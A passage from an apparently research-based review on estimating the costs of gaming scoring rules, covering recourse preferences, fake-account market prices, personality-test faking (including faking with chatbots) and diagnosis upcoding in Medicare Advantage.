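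Both papers by Rawal and Lakkaraju used simulated comparisons. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) collected comparisons from people who were asked to imagine that a bank had refused them a loan. In a pilot, 20 online workers compared pairs of plans for getting the loan. One plan in each pair involved less total change, and the other was easier according to weights that the researchers had set for everyone. Participants preferred the plan rated easier only 36% of the time, so the weights predicted their choices worse than chance.

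In the main study, 41 people each made 25 comparisons, which Choudhury and colleagues used to estimate a separate set of weights for each person. In a later session, participants chose the plan favoured by their own weights over a plan with less total change 80% of the time. The two percentages come from different people and different pairs of plans, and the choices were hypothetical. The results still suggest that a single set of costs can badly misrepresent individuals.

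The pilot participants also ranked the features differently. One put credit score second among the features they would most readily change, and another put it last. The Nairobi model cannot produce different rankings because it gives each person a single gaming ability. Participants in the main study also had limits on how far a feature could change. One would not consider a credit score above 780, because reaching it would take years of paying on time, and another ruled out a pay rise of more than 20% without changing jobs. A quadratic cost does not capture these limits because it rises smoothly through them.

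Other researchers have tried to ask people fewer questions or none. *Cost-Adaptive Recourse Recommendation by Adaptive Preference Elicitation* (2024) learns a person's cost matrix from a series of questions and recommends changes that account for every matrix still consistent with the answers. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) had 14 AI models stand in for rejected loan applicants and rate their willingness to follow different plans. All the models tended to prefer plans that required less change, but the correlation ranged from 0.15 to 0.76, so the measured importance of cost depends heavily on the model chosen.

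#### Why recourse costs are not gaming costs

Recourse is meant to change a person's real circumstances. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) describes it as the set of least-effort actions that are causally effective. The participant who thought about years of paying on time was estimating the cost of becoming a better borrower, which is different from the cost of raising their score while remaining just as likely to default.

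Features can rank in opposite orders on recourse cost and gaming cost. Real income may be the hardest item on a loan application to raise, yet the easiest to fake if nobody checks. Asking for a smaller loan takes no effort, but the applicant gives up money they wanted, and lying about income does not reduce that loss. Recourse costs are a better guide to gaming costs for features such as the number of texts, which people raise in the same way whether or not they are being honest.

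A survey about gaming would therefore have to ask which record people could change most easily while everything else in their lives stayed the same. Respondents might not admit to knowing how to forge a payslip. The Kenyan survey reduced this problem by asking about other people's behaviour.

### What the market for fake accounts charges

Where people sell the means of gaming, a lender or platform can look up the price. The best-documented example is the text-message code that many websites require before opening an account. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards or virtual numbers receive these codes for people who want fake accounts. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of a code for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

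The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for an SMS verification code in the year to July 2025. A code cost $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID. It cost 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in Britain and 8 cents in Russia. By platform, the average was 8 cents for Meta, 10 cents for X and Instagram, 12 cents for Amazon, 89 cents for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

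The market price of an account reflects an efficient supplier's costs plus a profit margin. It is a useful correction to surveys because it depends little on the buyer's own skill. Someone who doesn't know how to run a SIM farm can still buy an account for 10 cents. The quadratic formula fits this market badly because the thousandth account can cost about as much as the first, or less with a bulk discount.

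Differences in price between platforms are a less reliable guide to how well each one resists gaming. One SIM card can open accounts on hundreds of platforms. According to the University of Cambridge, vendors recover the card's cost by selling verification codes for the most popular services and then profit from the rest. WhatsApp and Telegram show users' phone numbers, so an account meant to look local needs a local number. In the 30 days before national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram, probably because demand increased. The price of gaming can therefore rise when gaming becomes more valuable, and a price recorded in a quiet month would then be too low.

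The index is also an average of asking prices. COTSI's *Methodology* explains that the index weights each price by the vendor's stock of codes and includes only vendors whose prices and stocks are openly available. A buyer who shops around may pay less than the average, but codes that do not work can raise the cost of each verified account. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and more than 90% with another. If each attempt costs 10 cents and the vendor gives no refunds, a working account costs about 48 cents from the first and at most 11 cents from the second.

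#### From fake accounts to fake reviews

Ratings and rankings usually depend on what accounts do, so a buyer needs activity as well as an account. COTSI cites a finding that €10 buys 90,000 fake views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments. A comment therefore costs 5 euro cents, 50 times as much as a like and 450 times as much as a view, so a platform that ranks posts by views relies on the cheapest of the three to fake.

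Fake product reviews can cost a seller much more if a shop counts only reviews from people who bought the product. Suppose a seller refunds a reviewer the full $20 price of an item that costs $5 to make and deliver, and the shop keeps a $3 commission on the sale. The seller receives $17, pays back $20 and has used up $5 of stock, so the review costs $8, before any fee to the reviewer. The advertised fee alone would be a poor estimate of this cost. The rule also makes faking more expensive for sellers of costly goods, so it would be easier to game for phone cases than for phones.

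#### The risk and reluctance that prices leave out

A vendor's price does not include the buyer's risk of getting caught. The vendor might lose a SIM card, while the buyer might lose an established business account. If a platform removes half of all fake accounts before they are of any use, each surviving account costs the buyer twice as much, plus any penalty. The size of this added cost depends on enforcement. When the NATO StratCom COE (2020), a research centre on strategic communications, reported 499 accounts it had confirmed were involved in manipulation, 482 were still active five days later. A later test by the centre found that X removed about half of the fake accounts and interactions it identified, while the other platforms removed few. Detection might therefore have added little to the buyer's cost in 2020 and a good deal more on X a few years later.

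A price also doesn't show how many people are willing to cheat. If half the users of a platform buy fake followers and the other half refuse on principle, the platform cannot tell which followers are real, even though everyone faces the same price. The platform can infer from a price of 10 cents that gaming is affordable, but it must observe people's behaviour to learn who buys and how much weight the follower count still deserves.

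## Laboratory studies of faking and of responses to scoring rules

Personality questionnaires in hiring let researchers compare how far people can game a feature with how far they actually do. An applicant can strongly agree with "I always finish what I start" even if it is false, which psychologists call faking. Faking an answer takes no money and almost no time.

In the standard experiment, people answer the same questionnaire twice, first honestly and then as if trying to get a particular job. Their personalities don't change between the two sittings, so any consistent rise in scores is gaming. Other experiments give the two instructions to different people, which prevents the first set of answers from influencing the second but doesn't show how much each person's score would change.

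Viswesvaran and Ones (1999) pooled the early experiments, in which people were told either to answer honestly or to fake good answers. Faking raised scores by about 0.5 standard deviations on average when different people followed the two instructions, and by about 0.7 when the same people followed both. A rise of 0.7 moves an average person above three quarters of honest respondents.

These experiments measure how much people can fake. Telling participants to fake removes most of their reluctance to lie and their fear of getting caught, so they are limited mainly by the top of the scale and their ability to guess what the employer wants. The experiments don't yield a cost parameter, because the researchers have no payment to compare with the response.

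### What applicants do when the job is real

Birkeland, Manson and colleagues (2006), in *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures*, compared job applicants with people who had no job at stake. Applicants scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness, 0.44 higher on emotional stability, 0.13 higher on openness and 0.11 higher on extraversion. These gaps are smaller than those in experiments that instructed participants to fake, and applicants seemed to distort mainly the traits that mattered for the job.

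The applicants' scores reflect their willingness to fake as well as their capacity to do so. An average rise of about 0.3 standard deviations could mean that everyone exaggerates a little, or that four in ten exaggerate by 0.7 and the rest tell the truth. The second case does more harm because the employer can't tell whose score to reduce, which is also the problem when people differ in their ability to game. Surveys suggest that people do differ in their willingness to exaggerate. *Faking Personality Assessment*, a review by the test publisher Hogrefe, cites research in which 32% of respondents admitted exaggerating their good traits on questionnaires and 15% admitted giving false answers.

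Applicants may also differ from non-applicants in their real personalities. *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests* avoids this problem by pooling 20 studies in which the same people answered once as applicants and once with little at stake. Their scores were moderately higher when they were applying. The gap was larger in studies where the application came first, perhaps because people who answer honestly first want to stay consistent when they later apply.

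Scores also varied slightly less among people when they were applying, which the quadratic model of gaming doesn't predict. If people shifted by different amounts, unrelated to their natural scores, the scores would spread out. The spread can shrink only if people with low natural scores tend to shift further. A likely reason is that someone who honestly ticks "strongly agree" can't go higher. Faking then moves different people towards the same score, and changing the intercept can't separate them again.

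Retesting people who are applying for a job both times reveals little about how far either score is from an honest one, because someone who exaggerates equally on both occasions will show no change. This limits the evidence from Hogan Assessments, one of the test publishers that doubt applicants fake much. Hogan points out that when applicants take a test again, only 5% of scores change by more than measurement error, and half of those fall, but these people were applying for a job both times.

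Personality scores predict outcomes less well when people have a reason to fake. In *Evaluating the Impact of Faking on the Criterion‐Related Validity of Personality Assessments*, Speer, Delacruz and colleagues compared 80 pairs of honest and motivated samples. The correlation between scores and outcomes such as managers' ratings was 0.05 to 0.08 lower in the motivated samples, depending on the trait, which left it at 64% to 72% of its value in the honest samples. Explained variation depends on the square of the correlation, so it fell to about 41% to 52% of its honest level. Validity fell among real applicants as well as among people following instructions. An employer that checks a test on its current staff, who have little reason to fake, will therefore overestimate how well it works on applicants.

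### Questions that are harder to fake

A forced-choice question asks people to choose between statements that sound equally flattering, such as "I finish what I start" and "I make friends easily". Applicants can't claim both, so to fake well they have to know which trait the employer values more. This resembles a large positive off-diagonal entry in the cost matrix, because raising scores on both traits together becomes very difficult.

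Cao and Drasgow's (2019) meta-analysis, *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?*, found that scores on forced-choice tests rose by an average of only 0.06 standard deviations when the stakes were high. Tests that balanced the statements for desirability resisted faking most consistently. But more than 120,000 of the participants came from one study of a military test. Trent and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the "honest" group in that study took the test alongside real selection tests, and nobody told them it was only for research. They probably had as much reason to fake as the comparison group, which would make the measured difference too small.

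*Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field* (Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues, 2023) used only studies that tested matched versions of both formats. Faking raised forced-choice scores by 0.41 standard deviations and single-stimulus scores by 0.75. For traits that were desirable in the context, the increases were 0.61 and 0.99. The forced-choice format therefore removes much of the faking, but a smaller share of it on the traits where applicants have most to gain.

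It is less clear that forced choice improves predictions. In the matched comparison, the two formats predicted outcomes about equally well overall, and forced choice did better when people faked. But in an experiment by Huber, Kuncel and colleagues (2021), reported in *Faking and the Validity of Personality Tests*, forced choice reduced faking without improving prediction, according to a summary by HumRRO, an American research organisation. Huber and colleagues suggest that ordinary questionnaires may keep some validity under faking because the answers reveal what people think an ideal employee is like.

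Cao (2016), in *Examining the fakability of forced-choice individual differences measures*, found a similar problem with vocational interest questionnaires. The 1,559 respondents exaggerated the interest that matched the job they were pretending to want. Forced-choice questions reduced exaggeration only for the other interests, and faking reduced predictive accuracy as much as it did with ordinary questions. Reducing the average exaggeration helps little if people still differ in how much they exaggerate, or if the trait that decides the outcome is still easy to fake.

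Forced choice can also discard information about honest people. In its strictest form, every point for one trait is a point lost for another, so everyone has the same total. Someone who is high on every trait may then get the same scores as someone low on every trait. *It's All Relative*, a meta-analysis of 49 samples, found that this problem varies considerably between tests.

Another approach is to ask for facts that an employer could check. Hogrefe's example replaces "I take on extra work" with "How many hours of overtime did you work last month?" Inventing a number is as easy as ticking a box, so the protection against faking depends on whether anyone checks. Tests can also limit the time people have to fake. *Rapid Response Measurement* describes tests that show one word or phrase at a time and require a quick yes-or-no answer. People instructed to fake their answers found this harder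 than faking an ordinary survey.

### Faking with a chatbot

Time limits may matter more now that applicants can ask a chatbot what the employer wants. In *Can a computer outfake a human?*, Phillips and Robie (2023) had several language models fake two personality tests. GPT-4 outscored 99.6% of students on the test that people find easier to fake and 91.8% on the harder one. In *Can ChatGPT outperform humans in faking a personality assessment while avoiding detection?*, Robie, Phillips and colleagues (2025) compared 100 sets of ChatGPT answers with those of 100 working adults. Without coaching, ChatGPT did not consistently do better than the adults. Current models are much more capable than the GPT-4 of 2023, so these early results are a poor guide to the limits of AI-assisted faking.

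Forced choice also seems to reduce faking by language models. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026), nine models answered as invented people with known personalities. Their answers were consistently flattering on rating scales, but much less so when they had to choose between equally desirable statements.

In the available data, applicants' ability to cheat with AI has so far grown faster than their use of it. Dabdoub and Pool, in *Testing After ChatGPT*, found almost no change in real applicants' average scores on two cognitive tests and one personality test after ChatGPT's release. Akhtar reports in *Can Candidates Use AI to Cheat on Assessments, and Does It Matter?* that the data covered more than a million applicants and the 27 months on either side of the release, so they end in early 2025. Akhtar, whose company sells assessments, also reports the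 researchers' explanation that time limits and questions that appear one at a time make it hard to copy a test into a chatbot. An AI agent that operates the browser itself would remove much of that difficulty.

Applicants' own reports suggest that use of generative AI in hiring assessments is rising. In *Candidate Generative AI Use in Pre‐Hire Employment Assessments* (2026), fewer than 3% of 5,675 applicants in 2024 said they had used generative AI, though up to 19% said they had used it in combination with tools such as search engines. Reported use was higher in 2025. Warning applicants about the consequences reduced reported use, but a warning also gives applicants more reason to deny using AI.

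### When people know the scoring rule

People fake the traits they think the employer rewards, and they may be wrong about which traits those are. In research with more than 13,000 participants, reported in *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2026), candidates emphasised their analytical strengths and played down empathy and creativity when they believed an algorithm was judging them. In a pilot that PsyPost (2026) describes, the researchers advertised for an event planner on the freelancing site Upwork and told half the applicants that a machine would verify their skills. Those applicants described themselves as much more analytical than those who expected a human reader.

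Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, removed this guesswork by telling participants both the rule and the cost of responding to it. They asked 100 people online to advise a relative on preparing a college application. An AI system scored the application on two features (résumé and cover letter) or four (adding an interview and a LinkedIn profile), and a bar chart showed how much each feature counted.

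Each participant had ten hours to divide among the features. The first four hours on a feature added 5 points each, the next four added 2.5 each, and any further hours added 1 each. When the résumé counted for much more than the cover letter, the best plan was to spend eight hours on the résumé and two on the letter. The table shows how many participants found the best plan in each version.

| Version | Best plan | All ten hours on one feature | Other plans |
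|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, similar weights | 21 | 0 | 6 |
| Four features, similar weights | 14 | 1 | 10 |
| Two features, unequal weights | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| Four features, unequal weights | 1 | 1 | 22 |

With unequal weights, people spread their time too evenly. On average, they spent 2.1 hours too little on the most important feature when there were two features, and 4.1 hours too little when there were four. In the four-feature version, 18 of the 24 participants spent time on the LinkedIn profile, although the best plan was to spend none on it. With similar weights, everyone who did not choose the best plan spent too long on the résumé, which had started with a lower score, as if they were trying to fix a weakness rather than maximise the total.

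Mistakes like these would distort an estimate of manipulation costs. In the four-feature version, the best plan raises the interview score by 30 points. Participants spent an average of 3.9 hours on the interview, which adds at most about 19 points. A researcher who used the response formula and assumed that participants had understood the rule would estimate the cost of raising the interview score to be at least 1.5 times its true value. The LinkedIn profile would look easier to change than it is. However, Ebrahimi and colleagues paid participants by the hour and mention no bonus for a good plan, so people with a real application at stake might take more care.

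Ebrahimi and colleagues show that a firm can do worse when people misread its rule and game it poorly, even if the firm knows about their mistakes. Suppose a school wants students who would score at least 1,200 on a test without coaching. It expects coaching to add 40 points, so it sets its cut-off at 1,240. A qualified student who would score 1,210 without coaching, but thinks the cut-off is 1,200, won't get coaching, and the school will reject them.

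Keeping the rule secret can cause the same problem. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study people who must infer a hidden rule from past decisions. They define the "price of opacity" as the extra error that a strategy-robust rule makes when it is hidden, and give conditions under which the rule would be more accurate if published. The Nairobi rules set payments instead of a cut-off, and hiding the robust ones did not cause this harm.

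Even people who understand a rule may dislike the effort of gaming it more than a simple calculation would suggest. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, model people who weigh losses more heavily than gains, judge their chances against a rough personal reference point, and overrate small chances. By default, losses count 2.25 times as much as gains. In a simplified version, an applicant who could spend 50 shillings on gaming to gain 90 does nothing, because the cost feels like 112.5 shillings. A lender that had raised its cut-off in expectation of gaming would then reject good applicants. In the model, people who fear rejection or overrate their chances can also game more than the lender expected.

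On one credit dataset, a rule designed for fully rational applicants was 76.1% accurate with such applicants and 69.5% accurate with biased ones. A rule designed for the biases was 82.4% accurate with biased applicants. But the applicants were simulated, and their biases came from the same theory as the rule, so the result doesn't show that real borrowers behave this way. People in Nairobi responded less to penalties than to payments, which weighs somewhat against loss aversion, although the floor on payments may explain the difference.

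With quadratic costs, a constant aversion to effort has the same effect on behaviour as a higher cost. If effort counts κ times as much as money, the response is β/(κc) instead of β/c. An experiment with payments measures κc, which is what a lender needs to predict behaviour. A price list or a record of hours measures only c, so predictions based on it overstate how much people will game.

### High cost, inattention or a wrong belief

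A weak response may mean that a feature is costly to change, that people haven't noticed the incentive, or that they are wrong about what the rule rewards. Suppose a lender offers 10 shillings per extra call, and people make two extra calls on average. The cost parameter may be 5. It may instead be 2, which would normally produce five extra calls, if only 40% of people have noticed the offer or if everyone has noticed but thinks it pays 4 shillings per call.

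| Explanation | Extra calls at 10 shillings | At 20 shillings | At 10, after a reminder | At 10, after correcting beliefs about the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High cost | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Inattention | 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Wrong belief | 2 | 4 | 2 | 5 |

The table assumes that the reminder only draws attention to the offer and that people misjudge both rates in the same proportion. Varying the payment separates natural behaviour from gaming, but it cannot distinguish between inattention, wrong beliefs and cost, because calls double in every row. Researchers can test for inattention by sending reminders to a random group, and for wrong beliefs by explaining the rate to another. They can also ask people what they think each call pays. If neither reminders nor explanations change behaviour, cost is the most likely explanation, and giving a random group free airtime would test it directly.

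Individual records also help distinguish inattention from a high cost. Under the inattention explanation, 60% of people make no extra calls and the rest make five, whereas if everyone faces the same high cost, each person makes about two.

Few studies separate the cost of changing a feature from people's beliefs about the scoring rule and the attention they give the task. Instructed faking gets people's attention and removes most of the risk, but participants still have to guess what the employer wants. Ebrahimi and colleagues fixed the cost of every change, so cost cannot explain why participants departed from the best plan, but carelessness, poor arithmetic or misread weights could. A comprehension test before the task and a randomly assigned bonus for good plans would help separate these explanations. In Nairobi, randomly showing the formula to some participants revealed how much beliefs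 mattered, since people who couldn't see it often changed their phone use in the wrong direction.

A lender needs to know which explanation is right because ignorance can disappear much faster than a real cost. If borrowers leave a feature alone only because they don't know it counts, one widely shared post explaining the rule could make the feature unreliable within days.

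## Evidence of gaming in health insurance and welfare programmes

An agency whose rule has been in force for years can rarely set payments by lottery the way Björkegren and colleagues did in Nairobi, so it has to infer the cost of gaming from records that people produced while the rule was already rewarding them. American health insurance offers some of the best-studied records. Members of Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, can stay in traditional Medicare, where the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service, or join Medicare Advantage, where it pays a private insurer a yearly sum for each member. According to *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, 55% of eligible members chose a private plan in 2025, and the payment should average $16,242 per member in 2026.

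Insurers would avoid sick people if they received the same payment for every member, so the payment rises with a member's risk score. The score is a linear rule with a published weight for each of about a hundred groups of diagnoses. The features are the recorded diagnoses, and the target trait is what the member's care will cost. Upcoding means raising the payment by recording more diagnoses, or more serious ones, than are warranted. Here the insurer does the gaming, and its costs include staff to search for diagnoses and the risk of prosecution.

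Insurers can find more diagnoses through chart reviews, in which they search a member's medical records for conditions the doctor did not report. KFF's *Chart Reviews Increase Payments to Medicare Advantage Insurers for 1 in 6* reports that 62% of members had at least one chart-review record in 2022. The reviews raised payments for 17% of members and removed a condition for just over 1%. This difference may arise partly because doctors forget more diagnoses than they invent, but insurers also have much more reason to look for omissions than for errors in their own favour.

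### Separating coding from sickness

A private plan whose members have high risk scores may be upcoding, or it may have attracted sicker people. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, separated the two explanations by tracking the average risk score of whole counties as private plans gained members. Suppose 20 of every 100 people in a county switch from traditional Medicare to private plans, and the plans' coding adds 0.1 to each switcher's score. The average score across everyone in the county, in either programme, rises by 0.02, whichever 20 people switch. If the plans attract sicker people but code them as traditional Medicare would, the county's average stays the same. Geruso and Layton found that private plans' members had scores 6% to 16% higher than they would have had in traditional Medicare. The method assumes that the county's health did not change as the plans grew.

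Curto, Politzer and colleagues (2025), in *Coding intensity variation in Medicare Advantage*, used death rates to measure inflated coding. If a plan's members are recorded as much sicker but die no more often, the difference probably comes from coding. They estimated average inflation of 8.4% in 2014, ranging from 1.1% to 22.2% among the 20 largest contracts. A plan that keeps sick people alive through better care would also appear to upcode by this measure.

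MedPAC compares people in private Medicare plans with those in traditional Medicare, adjusting for characteristics such as age, sex and eligibility for Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes. It projects that scores in private plans will be about 10% higher in 2026. A cut of 5.9%, the minimum the law requires, leaves them about 4% too high, which will account for $22 billion of a total excess payment of $76 billion. Most of the rest arises because private plans attract people who cost less than their scores predict, which can happen without gaming.

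The $22 billion is well below the $40 billion that MedPAC had projected for 2025, which *Strategic Feature Selection* (Kaur, Patil and colleagues, 2026) quotes. MedPAC attributes the fall in its estimate of total excess payments mainly to a new formula that drops some diagnoses and to newer data showing slower growth in scores.

Insurers dispute these estimates. Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memo for the industry group Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis by leaders of the agency that runs Medicare. It puts the coding gap at 1.5% to 2%, lower than MedPAC's figure both before and after the legal cut. MedPAC's method is open to challenge because it counts any difference in health that its adjustments miss as a difference in coding. But two studies that did not rely on those adjustments, one by Geruso and Layton and the other by Curto and colleagues, also found gaps larger than 2%, though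 in older data.

None of these methods can distinguish a false diagnosis from a true one that a doctor in traditional Medicare would have left out. Either kind can make the payment formula overpay, because the formula's weights come from traditional Medicare's records. Suppose doctors there record depression only in serious cases, which add $3,000 a year to a patient's costs, so the formula pays $3,000 for the diagnosis. An insurer that also records mild cases, which add $500, gets $2,500 too much for each one, even though every diagnosis is true. This fits the definition of gaming used for phone calls, since the record changes while the patient's health stays the same. But it isn't fraud, and an auditor who checks the diagnosis against the medical record will find nothing wrong.

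Much like the lower intercept in the earlier theory, the 5.9% cut corrects for average gaming but not for differences in gaming between plans. MedPAC estimates that 16% of members in 2024 were in plans whose coding raised scores by less than the cut, so those plans lost money. Eight organisations had scores more than 20% above the level in traditional Medicare and kept most of the gain.

### The diagnoses and insurers behind the gap

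Kronick, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Insurer-Level Estimates of Revenue From Differential Coding in Medicare Advantage*, estimated how much each insurer gains from coding differently. In 2021 the average risk score was 1.26 in private plans, compared with 1.07 for a similar group in traditional Medicare. They attribute all of the 0.19 difference to coding and value it at $33 billion, 42% of which went to UnitedHealth. UnitedHealth's scores were 0.28 too high, while those of Kaiser Permanente, another large insurer, were only slightly raised.

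These figures give a rough idea of relative costs. Every insurer faces the same weights, so with quadratic costs the rise in its scores is inversely proportional to its cost parameter. UnitedHealth's parameter would be 0.19/0.28, or about two thirds, of the parameter for an insurer with the average rise. The model also implies that insurers spent half of what they gained, about $16.5 billion, on obtaining the extra diagnoses. Comparing this with their actual spending on chart reviews and similar work would be a good test of the quadratic assumption.

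A low average doesn't rule out false coding, because an insurer could in principle report some false diagnoses while missing as many true ones. Kaur and colleagues cite a Justice Department announcement that Kaiser affiliates paid $556 million in 2026 to settle allegations under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. The settlement doesn't prove the allegations.

The differences are concentrated in a few conditions. In a companion article, which Kaur and colleagues summarise, Kronick and his co-authors found that ten groups of diagnoses accounted for almost all of the 2021 gap under the new formula:

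- diabetes
- heart failure
- chronic kidney disease
- chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)
- rheumatoid arthritis
- paralysis of one side of the body
- morbid obesity
- major depression
- alcohol use disorder
- drug use disorder

The other hundred or so groups contributed little. Some of the gap came from new diagnoses and some from persistence, meaning that private plans were more likely to record a condition again the following year. These repeat diagnoses may often be honest, because most of the conditions last for years and a doctor with no financial reason to record them again may not bother. Repeating diagnoses is also an easy way to raise a score, because the insurer already knows which patients to check.

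*Medicare Advantage coding intensity during the first year of the V28 risk* (Johnson, 2026) examined the ten conditions that contributed most to the gap under the old formula. Within those conditions, just 29 of the diagnosis codes that remain in the new formula accounted for 52% of the difference in coding rates, mainly codes for diabetes, heart failure, COPD and morbid obesity.

Researchers had already guessed which diagnoses would be easy to add. In *Association of Insurance Mix and Diagnostic Coding Practices in New York State Hospitals*, Dragan, Desai and colleagues (2022) used a list of "commonly upcoded" conditions that included depression, COPD, chronic kidney disease and the complications of diabetes. They describe these as more discretionary, because they typically don't involve laboratory tests or scans, or because they follow from another condition. Their list of conditions unlikely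 to be upcoded included epilepsy, multiple sclerosis, skull fractures and paralysis. These lists mostly agree with the 2021 results, but one form of paralysis is among the ten groups that insurers code most differently. Inventing a new case of paralysis would be hard, but it would be much easier to copy an old one forward from the records of a stroke patient who has largely recovered.

A diagnosis can contribute a lot to the gap without being easy to game. Suppose diagnosis A pays $4,000 and insurers record it for an extra 1% of members, while B pays $1,000 and they record it for an extra 2%. A adds $40 per member to the gap and B adds $20. But for each $1,000 of payment, B's recorded rate rises by 2 percentage points and A's by 0.25 points. B is therefore eight times as manipulable, although A costs the government twice as much. Kaur and colleagues based the manipulation costs in a simulation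 largely on each group's contribution to the gap. They call the result a proxy, not an estimate of the true costs.

A change in the payment formula can provide something closer to an experiment. In 2019, Medicare began paying private plans more for patients with recorded dementia, having previously paid nothing extra. *Trends in Incident Dementia Diagnosis Before and After Medicare Risk Adjustment* reports that dementia diagnoses then rose in private plans while they kept falling in traditional Medicare, which shows roughly what would have happened without the payment. The rise can't be used to estimate a manipulation cost, however, because insurers may have been finding patients whom doctors had missed. Private plans had diagnosed less dementia than traditional Medicare, and the new payment narrowed the difference. The data also end in 2020, when the pandemic kept people away from doctors.

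### Ranking insurers when nobody knows the truth

An auditor who can't tell what the true rate of a diagnosis is may still be able to tell which insurers are most willing to exaggerate it. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, model an insurer that chooses the share of its members, d, for whom it records a diagnosis. It picks the share that maximises

payment(d) − λ · cost(d − d*)

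Here d* is the share of people who truly have the condition, and λ is the deterrence parameter, which measures how strongly expense, scruples and fear of audits deter the insurer from gaming. Insurers with a low λ game the most. All insurers have the same payment and cost functions and differ only in λ and d*.

Take the simplest case, where the payment equals d and the cost is the square of the exaggeration. The insurer stops when a little more exaggeration costs as much as it brings in, which gives

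d = d* + 1/(2λ)

In an example from Chang and colleagues, one insurer has a λ of 10 and reports that 10% of its members have a condition, when only 5% do. A second insurer has a λ of 30 and sicker members, and reports a rate of about 13.7% when the true rate is 12%. The second insurer looks worse because its reported rate is higher, although it exaggerates much less.

The auditor sees only the reported rates. If none of the first insurer's members had the condition, the whole 10% would be exaggeration, and λ would be 1/(2 × 0.10) = 5. If all of them were truly ill, there would be no exaggeration, and λ would be infinite. Any value from 5 upwards fits the data, so λ is only partly identifiable. The auditor again doesn't know the natural behaviour, and here there is no second payment level to help work it out. Ranking insurers by their lowest possible λ doesn't help, because the second insurer's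 minimum is about 3.7 and the auditor would investigate the wrong one.

The auditor can rank the two insurers if it can work out what both would report for the same patients. With the second insurer's members, the first would report 12% + 5% = 17%, compared with the second's 13.7%. The auditor still doesn't know how many of these patients are ill, but the ranking is the same however many are.

| True rate among these patients | λ of first insurer | λ of second insurer |
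|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| 12% | 10 | 30 |
| 13% | 12.5 | 75 |

Chang and colleagues prove that this holds for any payment that rises with exaggeration at a constant or decreasing rate and any cost that rises with it at an increasing rate. The table also shows that a ranking omits how much insurers differ in their willingness to game. The second insurer could be almost as willing as the first or six times as reluctant. If every insurer exaggerated by the same amount, the ranking would be uninformative.

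No patient belongs to two insurers at once, so the auditor has to predict what another insurer would have recorded. Chang and colleagues treat this as a causal problem, with the insurer as the treatment and the diagnosis as the outcome. They fit a model that predicts diagnoses from patients' characteristics and insurer, use it to predict each patient's diagnosis under a different insurer, and compare the averages. This method assumes that patients with the same recorded characteristics are alike whichever insurer they chose, and that any kind of patient could be found with any insurer.

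The simulated data covered 20 agents and met these conditions by design. When the agents' patients differed greatly, auditing the seven agents that the causal method ranked highest caught 86% of the five worst offenders on average. A method that looks for unusual records caught 52%. Over the full range of audit sizes, ranking agents by their reported rates did worse than choosing at random. When the agents' patients were similar, the causal method did no better than the search for unusual records.

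The test on real Medicare data provides much weaker evidence. Chang and colleagues had no access to private insurers' claims, so they used traditional Medicare and treated each American state as a single agent. They used the records of 37,893 people to rank the states by how readily doctors diagnosed uncomplicated diabetes, then compared the ranking with 104 statistics about each state. Four of the five statistics most associated with a high ranking measured how many hospitals or other providers were run for profit, which fits the suspicion that such providers upcode more. But only one of the five was statistically significant (correlation 0.29, p = 0.036), and 104 comparisons would produce about five significant results by chance.

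It is also doubtful that providers in this test had much incentive to upcode. Geruso and Layton chose traditional Medicare as their baseline because diagnoses there don't affect most payments to providers. Uncomplicated diabetes is also an odd feature to look for, since someone upcoding a diabetic patient would record a complication, which might lower the rate of uncomplicated cases.

#### A ranking of private plans

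Chang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage*, later applied the method to private plans. They followed 128,455 people who left traditional Medicare for a private plan in 2019. These people's 2018 diagnoses came from doctors with little reason to exaggerate, so they give a fairer picture of health than a private plan's own records. The study compared plans only with others offered in the same counties, among people with similar earlier risk scores, and combined the results into a national ranking of 427 contracts using the Bradley–Terry model, which turns pairwise comparisons into scores.

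Members of highly ranked contracts were less likely to receive treatment for the conditions on their records. For each decile down the ranking, the share of COPD patients who received a relevant treatment rose by 1.08 percentage points, and the share for diabetes with complications rose by 0.13 points. This supports the ranking, because a patient with an invented diagnosis doesn't need treatment for it. However, plans that neglect sick people or find milder cases would show the same pattern.

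The contracts' individual ranks are uncertain. Half the contracts had fewer than 50 members in the data, and resampling those members often moved a typical contract's rank by dozens of places. People who switch plans may also differ from those who stay. For example, someone who expects a diagnosis may choose a particular plan for that reason, and the plan will then look like an upcoder.

In Los Angeles County, the contracts that most often recorded diabetes with complications were not the ones that most often recorded diabetes without complications. Substitution may explain some of this, because a patient moved into the first group leaves the second. Insurers may also differ in which diagnoses they are good at gaming. A single λ per insurer can't represent such differences, just as a single gaming ability per person could not in the Nairobi model.

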